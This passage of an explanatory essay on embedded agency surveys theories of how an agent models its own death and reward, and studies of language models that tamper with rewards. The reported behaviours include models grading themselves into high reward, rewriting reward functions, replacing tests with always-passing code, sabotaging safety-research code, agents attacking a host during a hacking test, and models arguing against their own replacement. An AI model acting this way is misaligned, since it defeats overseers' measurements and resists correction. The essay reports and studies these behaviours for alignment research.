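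Metoyer also observed ordinary reward hacking and distinguished it from reward tampering. Some agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key, because each pick-up relieved a need. They exploited what the reward measured without altering the reward channel. When the needs grew quickly, these agents did badly even by their own reward, averaging −0.94, because the other two needs kept rising.

### What do language models do when they can affect their own score?

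Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an outside measure of quality sets the reward.
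- **Honest:** the model also grades its answer, but the outside measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is the reward.

Under Selfgrade, a model that always gives itself full marks gets the highest possible reward, whatever it writes. Llama learned to do nearly this on the summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading.

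On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade, where the models' own grades determined their reward, and by about 0.55 under Honest, where they did not. Control of the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the gap, but the models overrated their summaries considerably even without it. On film reviews, the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but still got about three-quarters of the answers right.

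This is reward tampering in the sense that the model sets its own reward. However, the researchers had given it the means to do so, and writing a high grade was no harder than writing a low one. Turner's account also predicts the result. High grades were followed by high rewards, so training would make them more common even if the model had no concept of reward.

A harder test is whether a model will tamper with how its reward is calculated. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then put them in a setting where they could rewrite their own reward function. Some did, although they had never been trained to. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a rate below 1 per cent in settings the models had not trained on, and says that neither retraining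 the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

This result supports both sides. It shows that ordinary reward hacking can spread to tampering without anyone teaching it. But the models left an exposed reward function alone more than 99 times in 100, which AIXI would be unlikely to do. According to the review, the artificial series of tasks probably doesn't resemble anything in normal training, and the evidence is positive but weak.

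Tampering becomes common if researchers make it easy and then reward it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model learning to write programs could also edit the function that tested them. During training, it learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass. The researchers designed the setup to produce behaviour they could study, and they stress that production systems don't normally let a model edit its own tests. Removing that permission would be simpler than changing the model.

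### Is ordinary reward hacking a step towards tampering?

Reward hacking without tampering is much easier to find. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of classic safety puzzles into text. In each puzzle, the model sees one reward, while a hidden score measures whether it behaved as the designers intended. Before training on the puzzles, models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden score. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, because the models settled on strategies with high visible reward before discovering safer ones. Some apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the puzzle, so harmless choices don't necessarily show good intentions.

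Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied reward hacking in more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the test program early with a code that signals success.

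That trick is probably best called reward hacking that borders on tampering. The model exploits a weakness in how the test reports its result instead of solving the exercise. It doesn't edit the stored reward, but it does interfere with the measurement that produces the reward.

More surprisingly, the model also tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12 per cent of the time when researchers asked it to work on that code. Nobody had rewarded it for sabotage, so a desire for reward alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly did not appear. What the model learned seems to have depended on what the cheating meant in context as well as on the reward it brought.

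Motives are just as hard to establish outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Cohen's argument about the two models of reward would lead one to expect this interest in the process that produces the score. But an agent that only wants to pass a test also has a reason to study the scorer, so the finding doesn't show that the agents valued the score for its own sake.

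Together, these results are more consistent with a system that has learned to pass tests than with one that optimises the number in a reward register. The difference may be small for someone relying on the work, because a program that only appears to pass is useless either way. It matters more for predicting behaviour, since a reward optimiser would leave any task as soon as it could reach the register, while a system that has learned to pass tests might never look for it.

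### Do language models expect to survive their own end?

Language models learn from text by people, who often write about wanting to live and fearing death. A model can therefore produce such talk without any belief about itself, so its plans are better evidence of what it believes. Suppose an agent makes a five-step plan in which the second step shuts down the only server it runs on. If it still expects to carry out the last three steps itself, it has made the anvil mistake, whatever it says about death. Arranging for another machine to finish the work would show that it understands its situation, even if it says it cannot die.

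Models can easily be trained to talk as if their survival matters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single questions and answers in which the speaker treats its continued operation as worth preserving. Asked whether it is alive, for example, the speaker says that it isn't in the biological sense, but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. When the researchers tested the models in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, the habit carried over. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model argued clearly for its survival, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

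Giving models a choice instead of asking for their views doesn't fully solve the problem. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model answers KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, but cautions that a KEEP answer doesn't show any objective, motive or intention to survive.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They told a model that it was currently in use and might be replaced by a slightly better system, then asked whether the replacement should go ahead. They also asked with the same performance figures but told the model that it was the replacement. A model shows the bias if it argues for keeping the old system when told it is the old system, and for switching when told it is the new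 one.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models showed this bias more than 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4. In the role of the old system, biased models often invented costs of switching, which they dismissed when the roles were reversed. More reasoning before the answer reduced the bias. One Qwen model showed it 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for a version trained to reason.

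These models clearly let an assigned role affect their judgement. This bias need not come from a belief about survival, since a hired advocate would also argue for either side without expecting to die if they lost. The bias shrank when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model, so what the model takes itself to be has some effect. Migliarini and colleagues also mention that earlier reports of agents resisting shutdown are disputed, because critics attribute the resistance to conflicting instructions.

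The experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) comes closest to separating what a model says from what it believes. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, making a separate version of each model for each of five answers. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to remove any preference, intention or value judgement. A model might learn that it is its weights and that it ends when no copy of them exists, but not that ending would be bad.

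The researchers then described a plan to permanently end one feature of the model's deployment and asked the model to approve it. They also asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere would be the model itself.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals to end it, in percentage points | Responses that call an identical deployment "me" |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | +45 | 70% |
| The running process | +52 | 0% |
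| The model family | +27 | 39% |
| The goal | +8 | 80% |
| The preferences | +24 | 83% |

Before this training, the models called an identical deployment "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. Resistance to ending the other features mostly fell with training, so the training didn't make the models more protective of everything.

The answers are also consistent with one another. Models that identified with their weights refused more often to have them deleted, but they approved a shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical deployment would take over. They approved only 18 per cent of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. The untrained models did not show this pattern, and their approval rates were 47 and 58 per cent. A model's belief about what counts as itself can therefore change its choices, even when its new training does not mention wanting to survive.

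This is still quite different from the anvil problem, which is about a false prediction. Hao and Ho's models were told what would happen and only had to decide whether it counted as their end. A model that identifies with its weights and accepts a copy as itself makes no factual error, because both versions of the model agree about which files exist and which processes are running. The choices were also hypothetical, so they don't show how the models would act with real control over their own files.

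There is little evidence on survival beliefs. These experiments measure what models say or choose when someone describes their end to them, but none measures whether an autonomous agent plans as if it will still exist afterwards.

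## How could an agent represent itself as part of the world?

A robot's model of a room can include the robot itself, down to the wiring of its chip. But the robot also has to work out which object in the model is itself, and which events in the chip correspond to the images it sees. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an essay that Bensinger wrote up from Yudkowsky's ideas, calls a belief about these links a bridge hypothesis. The robot can test and revise it like any other belief.

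The essay's example is a very simple agent called Cai. It sees only cyan, yellow and magenta, and so far it has seen CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile in a 3 × 3 grid, and that each group of four colours shows its neighbours to the south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit the data:

- Black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The laws by which tiles change shade are complicated and have several exceptions.
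- Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else ever changes. However, a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

The first hypothesis has a simple bridge and complicated physics, while the second has a complicated bridge and simple physics. They agree on all sixteen colours but predict different ones next. Bensinger warns against making bridges either too complicated or too simple. With enough complicated bridges, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each produce some elaborate experience. If it insisted on very simple bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

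### Two rules that agree until the register fails

Suppose a cleaning robot has an accurate model of its room. Register 7 in its chip holds the latest camera image, along with a reward equal to the clean fraction of the floor in that image. Two bridge rules fit everything the robot has experienced:

- **Register rule:** my percept is whatever register 7 holds, and if the register is destroyed, I get no more reward.
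- **Scene rule:** my percept is the scene in front of the camera, and my reward is the clean fraction of the real floor.

With 100 steps left, the robot compares three plans:

| Plan | Total reward under the register rule | Total reward under the scene rule | Reward that really arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean as usual | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Write a permanent reward of 1 into register 7 and leave the floor filthy | 100 | 0 | 100 |
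| Open a steam valve, which leaves the floor spotless and ruins the chip | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A robot that believes the scene rule opens the valve and destroys itself. One that believes the register rule stays away from the valve but overwrites its reward. The false survival belief and the motive to tamper therefore both depend on which rule the robot believes, and the rule that removes the false belief also creates the motive. The Cable and Viewpoint programs differ on the same point in the anvil case, as do the proximal and distal models in the reward case.

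A technician could resolve this by writing a test image into register 7 for a minute. The robot would then learn that the steam is dangerous, but also that tampering works. To teach it only about the steam, the designers would have to make it value the modelled floor instead of the reward.

Even that robot needs the right bridge to infer the state of the floor from an image. In a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) considered a Cartesian agent that wants real paperclips. Unlike the reward maximiser, it might tamper by mistake, altering its camera to show paperclips in the belief that this creates real ones.

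The register rule above also includes a clause about what happens when the register is gone. In a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger argues that a complete bridge for an agent that can die must specify when the agent will receive no data. The agent has to believe this before it dies, since it can't update afterward. While it is alive, its experience can't rule out a rival clause in which another register becomes "what I see" once the first is gone. The rival clause may need more bits, but that depends on the language the agent uses for its hypotheses.

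### Do bridges only move the problem?

One reader of Bensinger's essays objected that bridge hypotheses only move the problem back a step. Suppose AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and sees the room upside down. It soon works out that the glass flips the image and the room has not changed. A bridge hypothesis looks like a second magnifying glass, this one inside the machine. The image passes through the glass, the lens, the cable and the register, and nothing marks one end of that chain as the self in a way that changes the agent's behaviour.

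The objection holds against a bridge that only explains images. Every program in AIXI's list already contains such a bridge, the part that turns its simulated world into percepts. An AIXI that learned this part perfectly would still plan actions for its chip to carry out after the chip had been crushed.

Bridges can also cover choices. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* mentions rules that link a decision to its effects or identify it with a physical state of the hardware. If "I choose left" is the same event as a certain transistor switching, then a chip without working transistors makes no choices. This belief would not affect how AIXI acts, because AIXI selects actions by a maximisation outside all the programs it uses to model the world, so the bridge would matter only to an agent defined differently.

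Designers also can't leave out bridges, the links between an agent's data and its world model. Bensinger points out that an agent without one would collect images and never learn from them. Designers could build in a fixed bridge that the agent never questions, but they would have to be certain it was correct, and it would fail if the hardware changed.

### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

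The most radical proposal removes the boundary between agent and environment. In their work on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau had put the agent's code inside the environment but kept an infinitely fast device outside to run it. Their 2012 proposal, *space-time embedded intelligence*, removes that device too in its most extreme form. The world is then a single machine with a tape, and the agent is a collection of bits on the tape that the machine runs by the same rules as everything else.

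Such an agent can end when something overwrites its bits, and it has only as much time and memory as the world provides. The framework describes these limits but doesn't specify what the agent believes or how it reasons. An outside observer can use the framework to compare collections of bits by the futures they lead to. Wyeth and Hutter think it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Few people have developed it further.

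### Reflective oracles

A more conservative approach keeps AIXI's structure and fixes its hypothesis class. The obstacle was the diagonal argument that, for any predictor, some program can consult it and do the opposite of what it predicts. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

The oracle answers questions of the form "does program $P$ print 1 with probability greater than $q$?", where $P$ may itself consult the oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is above $q$ and no if it is below $q$. If the probability equals $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

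Suppose $P$ queries the oracle about whether $P$ will print 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answered yes, $P$ would print 0, and if it always answered no, $P$ would print 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, $P$ prints 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in that case, so its answer is consistent.

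Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this device in 2015 to build reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle, and a program of the same kind can compute its policy. Two reflective AIXIs can therefore each include the other among their hypotheses, which ordinary AIXIs cannot do. This gives them the "grain of truth" that guarantees convergence to correct predictions.

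Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein later proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each of the oracle's answers and the guess will eventually stop changing. Wyeth and Hutter consider this one of the design's main attractions, because it gives reflective AIXI a randomised algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. Ordinary AIXI is known to be limit computable only if its actions need only be nearly optimal.

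Reflective AIXI is less good at representing its own death. The oracle has to answer questions about every program, including those that stop producing output, and it answers as if those programs had printed something. This leaves no probability missing, so the agent's model contains no death in the sense of Martin and colleagues.

This could make the agent take more risks. In the "perilous" environment, choosing 2 gives a higher reward than choosing 1 but ends the interaction half the time. If a single bit encodes the reward, the oracle supplies a reward of 1 or 2 whenever the environment outputs nothing. Always choosing 2 is then worth at least 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy, so the agent takes the risk. Like any AIXI, it can still consider a future of black images and no reward, but the designers would have to make sure that dangerous programs print those outputs.

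### Predicting one's own choices

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It learns what it tends to do by observing its own actions. It plans only its next action, estimating the total reward that would follow each option if it then behaved as it predicts it will.

This changes how the agent evaluates damage to itself. AIXI assumes it will choose the best action in every later cycle, whatever has happened to its chip. Self-AIXI can assign some weight to a policy that chooses well until an anvil falls on the chip and then sends the same useless command forever. If the resulting rewards would be low, Self-AIXI has a reason to avoid the anvil. It could also see some value in a faster chip if it expected to choose better afterwards.

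Self-AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, weights possible policies and environments independently, so observing its own actions changes its beliefs about its policy but not about its environment. Suppose it considers two policies, careful and reckless, and two environments, one with a trap and one without. If it observes itself taking an action that is nine times as likely under the careful policy as under the reckless one, the odds on the careful policy rise ninefold and the odds on the trap stay the same.

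The same separation affects the agent's predictions about an anvil falling on its chip. One hypothesis describes the room, including the chip breaking, and another describes the agent's choices. Nothing connects the broken chip to the agent's commands becoming useless, so a policy that fails after the anvil falls needs a separate rule for that failure. Like a program that predicts the DEATH symbol, such a policy starts with little weight, and the agent can't gather evidence for it unless something damages the chip.

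The theory also requires the set of policies to include an optimal one. Wyeth, Hutter and their colleagues prove in separate work that reflective oracles can supply such a set.

### One program for the agent and its world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Each of its hypotheses is a whole "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and can include how the agent learns and how other agents learn about it. Joint AIXI's hypothesis class does not include the process that generates its own actions. The paper uses reflective oracles to include that process, calls the result a reflective universal inductor, and proves that the resulting agents have a grain of truth.

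The agent's beliefs about itself and about the world are now linked, since one short program can account for both. Suppose the agent's own program takes 1,000 bits. A universe that also contains an unrelated agent of the same size takes about 2,000 bits. A universe with a second copy of the first agent might take only 1,020, with the extra 20 bits specifying that the program runs twice. The universe with the copy therefore starts with $2^{980}$ times as much weight as the universe with that particular unrelated agent. There are so many possible unrelated agents that the universes containing them may still have more weight in total. Even so, the framework's central theorem on this point is that a Solomonoff-style prior always creates some connection between the agent's policy and its surroundings.

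The paper mainly applies this to cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks with probability $q$ that the other player will make the same choice as it does, and otherwise expects a coin flip. Cooperating is then worth $3q + 1.5(1-q)$ and defecting is worth $q + 3(1-q)$, so the agent should cooperate if $q$ is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The paper proves that such agents converge to policies that are each close to the best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself.

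Linked beliefs might also help an agent predict its own death. If the shortest description of the universe has the agent's program running on two chips, then seeing an anvil stop one chip from sending commands is evidence that an anvil would stop the other too. The description needs no extra rule for the agent's own chip, because the same physics governs both.

Whether the agent acts on this depends on how it plans. Suppose that in 99 per cent of its universes, by weight, an anvil would crush its chip. The agent would then send only blank commands and get no reward. In the other 1 per cent, the chip would survive, and lifting its arm would earn 0.9. The next image is black in either case. An agent that uses its predictions of its own later actions values the step after the anvil at 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

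An agent with a self-model can still make the anvil mistake if it plans like AIXI, by picking the best later action. When it considers lifting its arm, it conditions on that action, which is possible only in universes where its chip is intact. This rules out all the other universes, so the agent values the step at 0.9. In effect, it takes its imagined choice as evidence that it is still alive. To avoid the mistake, the agent must also stop treating its future actions as guaranteed.

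### Has updateless decision theory already solved this?

Some researchers thought this effort was unnecessary. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses a plan that assigns an output to every possible input, rather than revising its beliefs as data arrive. It compares plans by considering what would happen in all the universes it cares about if its decision algorithm produced each plan's outputs.

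In 2014 Dai told Bensinger that Bensinger might be spending a lot of time writing up a solved problem. Dai's argument starts from the fact that mathematical truths have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer, whatever it is made of, will ever find a counterexample. A decision algorithm's output is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences wherever a physical system runs the algorithm. The agent can consider what would happen in the room if its algorithm returned "left", and needs no special rule about its experiences.

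Another participant applied this to the anvil. The agent searches each modelled universe for things whose behaviour depends on its output. After an anvil falls on its computer, fewer things depend on its output, so the agent can achieve less. Unless it has very strange preferences, it will leave the anvil alone. It would also value a faster machine, because that would let its output affect more.

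Yudkowsky agreed that the theory might contain part of the answer, but he wouldn't call it a full solution. The equation he used to describe it maximises over maps from sensory inputs to actions, so someone must already have decided what counts as an input. It also relies on a component nobody had built, which would work out the consequences of uncertain mathematical facts. It doesn't specify which universes to consider, how to recognise the agent's algorithm inside them, or how an agent made of parts should modify itself.

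Dai replied that a sensory pre-processor could put the data into any format, and asked why this wasn't enough. Yudkowsky asked what should happen when the agent adds a new sensor. He thought it more natural to let an agent treat any event in its memory as an observation, which again requires a bridge hypothesis.

Dai and Bensinger also disagreed about what counts as a solution. Dai thought it was enough to reduce this problem to another one that people have to solve anyway. Bensinger answered that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or helps us understand the original.

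Dai's approach improves the question. The cleaning robot now has to determine whether its arm would move differently if its algorithm returned a different answer, rather than whether register 7 is "what I see". But the theory provides no method for determining this, and the argument about the anvil depends on one.

### Which computations does the world run?

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a way for an agent to represent itself as part of the world. Their agent's hypotheses combine claims about which physical states the world can be in with claims about what every program in some large set would output. The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for itself by asking whether the world runs that code, and on what inputs.

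Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in her interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent imagines that its own program, given the input "red room", outputs "raise the left arm", and then that it outputs "raise the right arm". If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the world must be running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

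The difference can be partial. Suppose the left arm rises with probability 0.9 if the output is "left" and 0.2 if it is "right". Both predictions give at least 0.2 to the arm rising and at least 0.1 to it not rising, so they overlap by 0.3. The world therefore runs the program with probability at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

For this calculation, the agent keeps a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by the distribution under which it does worst, as in Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic treatment of missing probability. The "infra-Bayesian" in the name refers to this extension of ordinary probability. If the agent assigned an ordinary probability to each output of its program, the method would conclude that more or less every program is always running.

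This approach also changes which hypotheses are simple. Kosoy's example is a towel thrown over a camera. To a Cartesian agent, "physics is normal until all the pixels go black, and then everything changes" is only slightly more complicated than normal physics. To a physicist, that hypothesis is absurd, because one camera among countless objects has no special importance. Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe the world from the physicist's point of view, so an exception for the agent's own camera makes a hypothesis much more complex. An exception that keeps the agent running after an anvil falls on it should add complexity for the same reason.

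AIXI couldn't easily learn to reason like this, even though it considers every computable hypothesis. A physicalist agent weights hypotheses using its own source code, and AIXI has no source code because it is incomputable. Kosoy and Appel argue more generally that highly intelligent Cartesian agents would need a great deal of data to accept physicalism, and that highly intelligent physicalist agents would also need a great deal to accept Cartesianism.

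### Why this agent can't want anything to stop

After an anvil crushes the chip, the two imagined outputs lead to the same physical future, so the agent no longer has any reason to think its program is running. This is the most direct way in any of these theories to represent "my computation stops".

However, the agent can never be certain that a program is not running. A description of the world in terms of chairs and robots might leave out computations that a description in terms of atoms would reveal, and there might be a still finer level below the atoms. Since the agent always prepares for the worst case, it gains nothing by wanting a program not to run, because in the worst case the program runs anyway. Its preferences must therefore be monotone, meaning that, other things being equal, it can never prefer that fewer computations run.

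For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, this makes death the worst outcome. Suppose the cleaning robot measures its losses from 0 to 1 per step and loses 0.4 per step by cleaning, or 40 over 100 steps. If it opens the steam valve after ten steps, it has lost 4 and counts each of the remaining 90 steps as a loss of 1, for a total of 94, so it leaves the valve shut. Adding a constant to the rewards can't make such an agent suicidal, but designers also couldn't rely on it to seek its own shutdown.

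The results are stranger when an agent has several copies, because only the best-off copy counts. If one copy loses 10 and another loses 90, the total loss is 10, so the agent never objects to creating another copy, however badly that copy fares. Likewise, an agent that cares about other people can't prefer that a program full of suffering stop.

Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have these forbidden preferences, and suggest several explanations. People may not be perfect physicalists, or something may be wrong with the theory. It may also be that, since no agent has died before, a reasonable agent always gives some probability to an apparent death turning out not to be death. A seeming preference for dying might then reflect hope for one of these "afterlives". Kosoy later wrote that every solution she knew of still required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

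The theory doesn't remove the motive for tampering either. A selfish agent wants the world to run its program on pleasant inputs, and it can arrange this by controlling the inputs. An unselfish agent can have a goal that isn't about its inputs, such as a world with many diamonds. But the theory defines such goals in terms of which computations the world runs, and Kosoy accepts that a simulated diamond is then as good as a real one. A cleaning robot built this way might simulate a spotless floor and leave the real one dirty.

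Kosoy and Appel have proved only foundational results. The bridge transform behaves sensibly when the agent learns more or describes the world in finer detail. If the world does have a strict boundary around the agent, and some further conditions hold, the theory gives the same losses as the ordinary theory. The proofs cover only finite sets and do not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. Kosoy and Appel also found no obvious way to define a physicalist version of AIXI.

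### What the proposals leave out

| Proposal | What it represents | What researchers have shown | Can it express "my computation stops"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded intelligence | The agent as bits on the world's tape | Mainly a framework of definitions | Yes, the world overwrites the bits, but the agent need not believe this |
| Reflective AIXI | Environments that may contain agents like itself | A suitable oracle exists and is limit computable | Only as a future of worthless percepts |
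| Self-AIXI | An environment and, separately, the agent's own policy | Reflective oracles can supply a suitable set of policies | Partly, as a policy that sends useless commands |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | One universe that produces both actions and percepts | The agent has a grain of truth, and its beliefs about itself and the world are linked | Partly, and the effect on its choices depends on how it plans |
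| Updateless decision theory | Everything that depends on the agent's algorithm | An informal argument about the anvil | Yes, if it can recognise its algorithm in the world |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Physical states and the computations they run | Basic properties of the bridge transform | Yes, but never with certainty |

None of these proposals explains how a machine with limited computing power should reason about itself. Reflective AIXI can represent other agents as powerful as itself, but only by using an oracle whose answers no computer can confirm. Embedded universal predictive intelligence depends on the same oracle. Ring and Orseau's agent has limited time and memory, but their framework provides no method of reasoning that fits within those limits. How much computation a physicalist agent needs depends on its hypotheses, and Kosoy expects that even a bounded version of Solomonoff's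 hypotheses would be computable but require an extremely large amount of computation.

How an agent could evaluate upgrades to itself is just as unsettled. To decide whether a faster chip is worth its price, a machine has to estimate how often it would choose well with each chip. Self-AIXI can represent the two success rates, but it can't explain why the faster chip's rate would be higher. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI's attitude to self-improvement an open question. Kosoy suggests studying upgrades first in a simpler theory, where an agent with an ordinary boundary can run experiments on a separate computer.

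There is also no proof that any of these agents would survive its first encounter with the steam valve. An agent that has never been damaged has to rely on the weights it initially gave its hypotheses. The proposals make the correct prediction easier to express, but it may still not outweigh the alternatives before the agent is damaged.

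## Do people believe in survival after death for the same reasons?

People, like AIXI, have to predict their own death without ever having experienced it. In a 2014 comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Gunnar Zarncke argued that people do this no better than AIXI. He wrote that small children underestimate dangers and that people who learn about death add an afterlife. Another commenter, Houshalter, thought AIXI's belief that its inputs will never stop was much like what the vast majority of people believe.

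Bensinger replied that if adults understood death no better than AIXI, they would routinely drop anvils on their heads. But someone can expect to survive death and still avoid it, so careful behaviour doesn't show what people believe or why. Under AIXI's formula, the agent keeps choosing actions in every future it considers, whatever it has learned. If human belief in survival had a similar cause, it should be nearly universal and depend little on upbringing.

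### How common is the belief?

*Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of adults in 35 countries. In the median country, 64 per cent said there is "definitely" or "probably" life after death. The figure was 85 per cent in Indonesia, 70 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Sweden. Many people were unsure. In Japan, 47 per cent thought there was an afterlife, but only 11 per cent said "definitely".

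Belief varies greatly with religious practice. Among Swedes who pray daily, 92 per cent believe in life after death, compared with 33 per cent of other Swedes. Education has no consistent effect. In Mexico, more educated people are more likely to believe (77 per cent against 61), while in Israel they are less likely to (52 per cent against 69).

Religion does not account for all belief in life after death. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) covers people in 22 countries who identify with no religion. The share who believe in life after death ranges from 19 per cent in Hungary to 65 per cent in Peru, as Aleteia (2025), a Catholic news site, reports.

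The survey did not define "life after death", and people seem to have understood it in different ways. In India, 43 per cent said they believed in it, but 48 per cent said they believed in reincarnation. At least 5 per cent of Indian adults must therefore believe in reincarnation without calling it life after death.

A fixed feature of the human mind cannot by itself explain differences this large. People might still share a tendency to expect survival, which their upbringing strengthens or suppresses. Psychologists have looked for such a tendency by asking less direct questions.

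### What do people think the dead can still do?

The psychologist Jesse Bering gave 84 people a one-page story that described a man's feelings, sensations and thoughts and ended with his sudden death. He then asked what the man could still do. The University of Arkansas' *Reading the Minds of the Dead* describes the questions, and Bering's thesis, *Intuitive conceptions of dead agents' minds* (2002), gives the overall pattern:

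| Kind of state | Example | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily need | Is he still hungry or thirsty? | It stops |
| Perception | Can he see the paramedics? | It stops |
| Emotion | Does he still feel love or anger? | It continues |
| Desire | Does he still want things? | It continues |
| Knowledge | Does he still remember and believe things? | It continues |

Afterwards, participants reported their own views on the afterlife. People with different beliefs made the same distinction between the states. Even some "extinctivists", who held that consciousness ends at death, attributed thoughts or emotions to the dead man. In a later magazine article, Bering wrote that about a third of the extinctivists' answers to questions about thoughts and emotions did so. One extinctivist thought the questions were silly, but added that of course the man knows he is dead, because he can see now that there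 is no afterlife.

Extinctivists and agnostics also took twice as long to deny that thoughts and emotions continue as to deny the other states.

Bering's explanation, the simulation constraint hypothesis, is that people judge a dead man's state by imagining themselves in his place. They can imagine being without hunger or sight because everyone has been free of hunger and has closed their eyes, but nobody remembers having no thoughts at all, so people imagine the dead man still thinking. The review *Religion and Morality* connects these experiments to a wider theory that the skills people use to understand one another's minds also lead them to sense that dead relatives are still present.

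If Bering is right, this is the closest human parallel to AIXI's fault. AIXI can't plan for a future in which it makes no choices, much as people can't imagine death without including themselves as observers. But people can correct the result by reasoning. Cyan, who had defended AIXI against Bensinger, said he couldn't grasp what it is like not to exist, but knew that he would no longer learn or act once he was dead, which is enough for making decisions.

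The experiment's results also have other possible explanations. A slow answer suggests that the extinctivist had to overcome a competing idea, but that idea could come from stories rather than from a limit of the imagination. Anyone who grew up with stories of ghosts and heaven has heard about dead people who love and remember, but seldom about dead people who are hungry. The questions may also have misled some participants, because a man whom paramedics are trying to resuscitate may not seem completely dead.

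Nobody can imagine from the inside what it is like to be under general anaesthetic, yet most people seem to accept easily that an anaesthetised patient is aware of nothing. So an inability to imagine having no experience can't be enough to make people believe that experience continues.

### Do children start with this belief or learn it?

If imagination alone produced the belief, it should appear before children have absorbed much religious teaching. In 2004, Bering and David Bjorklund published experiments from Bering's thesis that tested this. Children watched a puppet show in which an alligator ate a mouse, and then answered questions about the mouse.

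Even children aged 4 to 6 tended to say that biological processes had stopped, for example that the mouse's brain no longer worked. When asked about the mouse's mind, the youngest were as likely to say that he could still be hungry as that he could still know things. Children aged 10 to 12 were more likely to say that knowledge continues than that hunger does. In another experiment with a wider range of questions, 11-year-olds and adults were more likely to say that knowledge, emotion and desire continue than that other states do, while 5-year-olds mostly did not distinguish between the states.

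Bering took this as evidence of a mechanism that develops as children grow up. But the youngest children's answers don't fit his hypothesis well. A 5-year-old knows what it is like not to be hungry, so she should be able to imagine a mouse that isn't hungry. She may just not know yet which abilities depend on a living body.

Paul Harris and Marta Giménez (2005) instead varied the story they told Spanish children aged 7 and 11 about a grandparent's death. One version had a medical setting with a doctor, and the other a religious setting with a priest. The children were more likely to say that the grandparent's functions continued after the religious version. Many said both that functions stopped and that they continued, giving a biological reason for the first answer and a religious reason for the second. Older children were also more likely to claim that the dead continue to function, as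 one would expect if children learn this belief.

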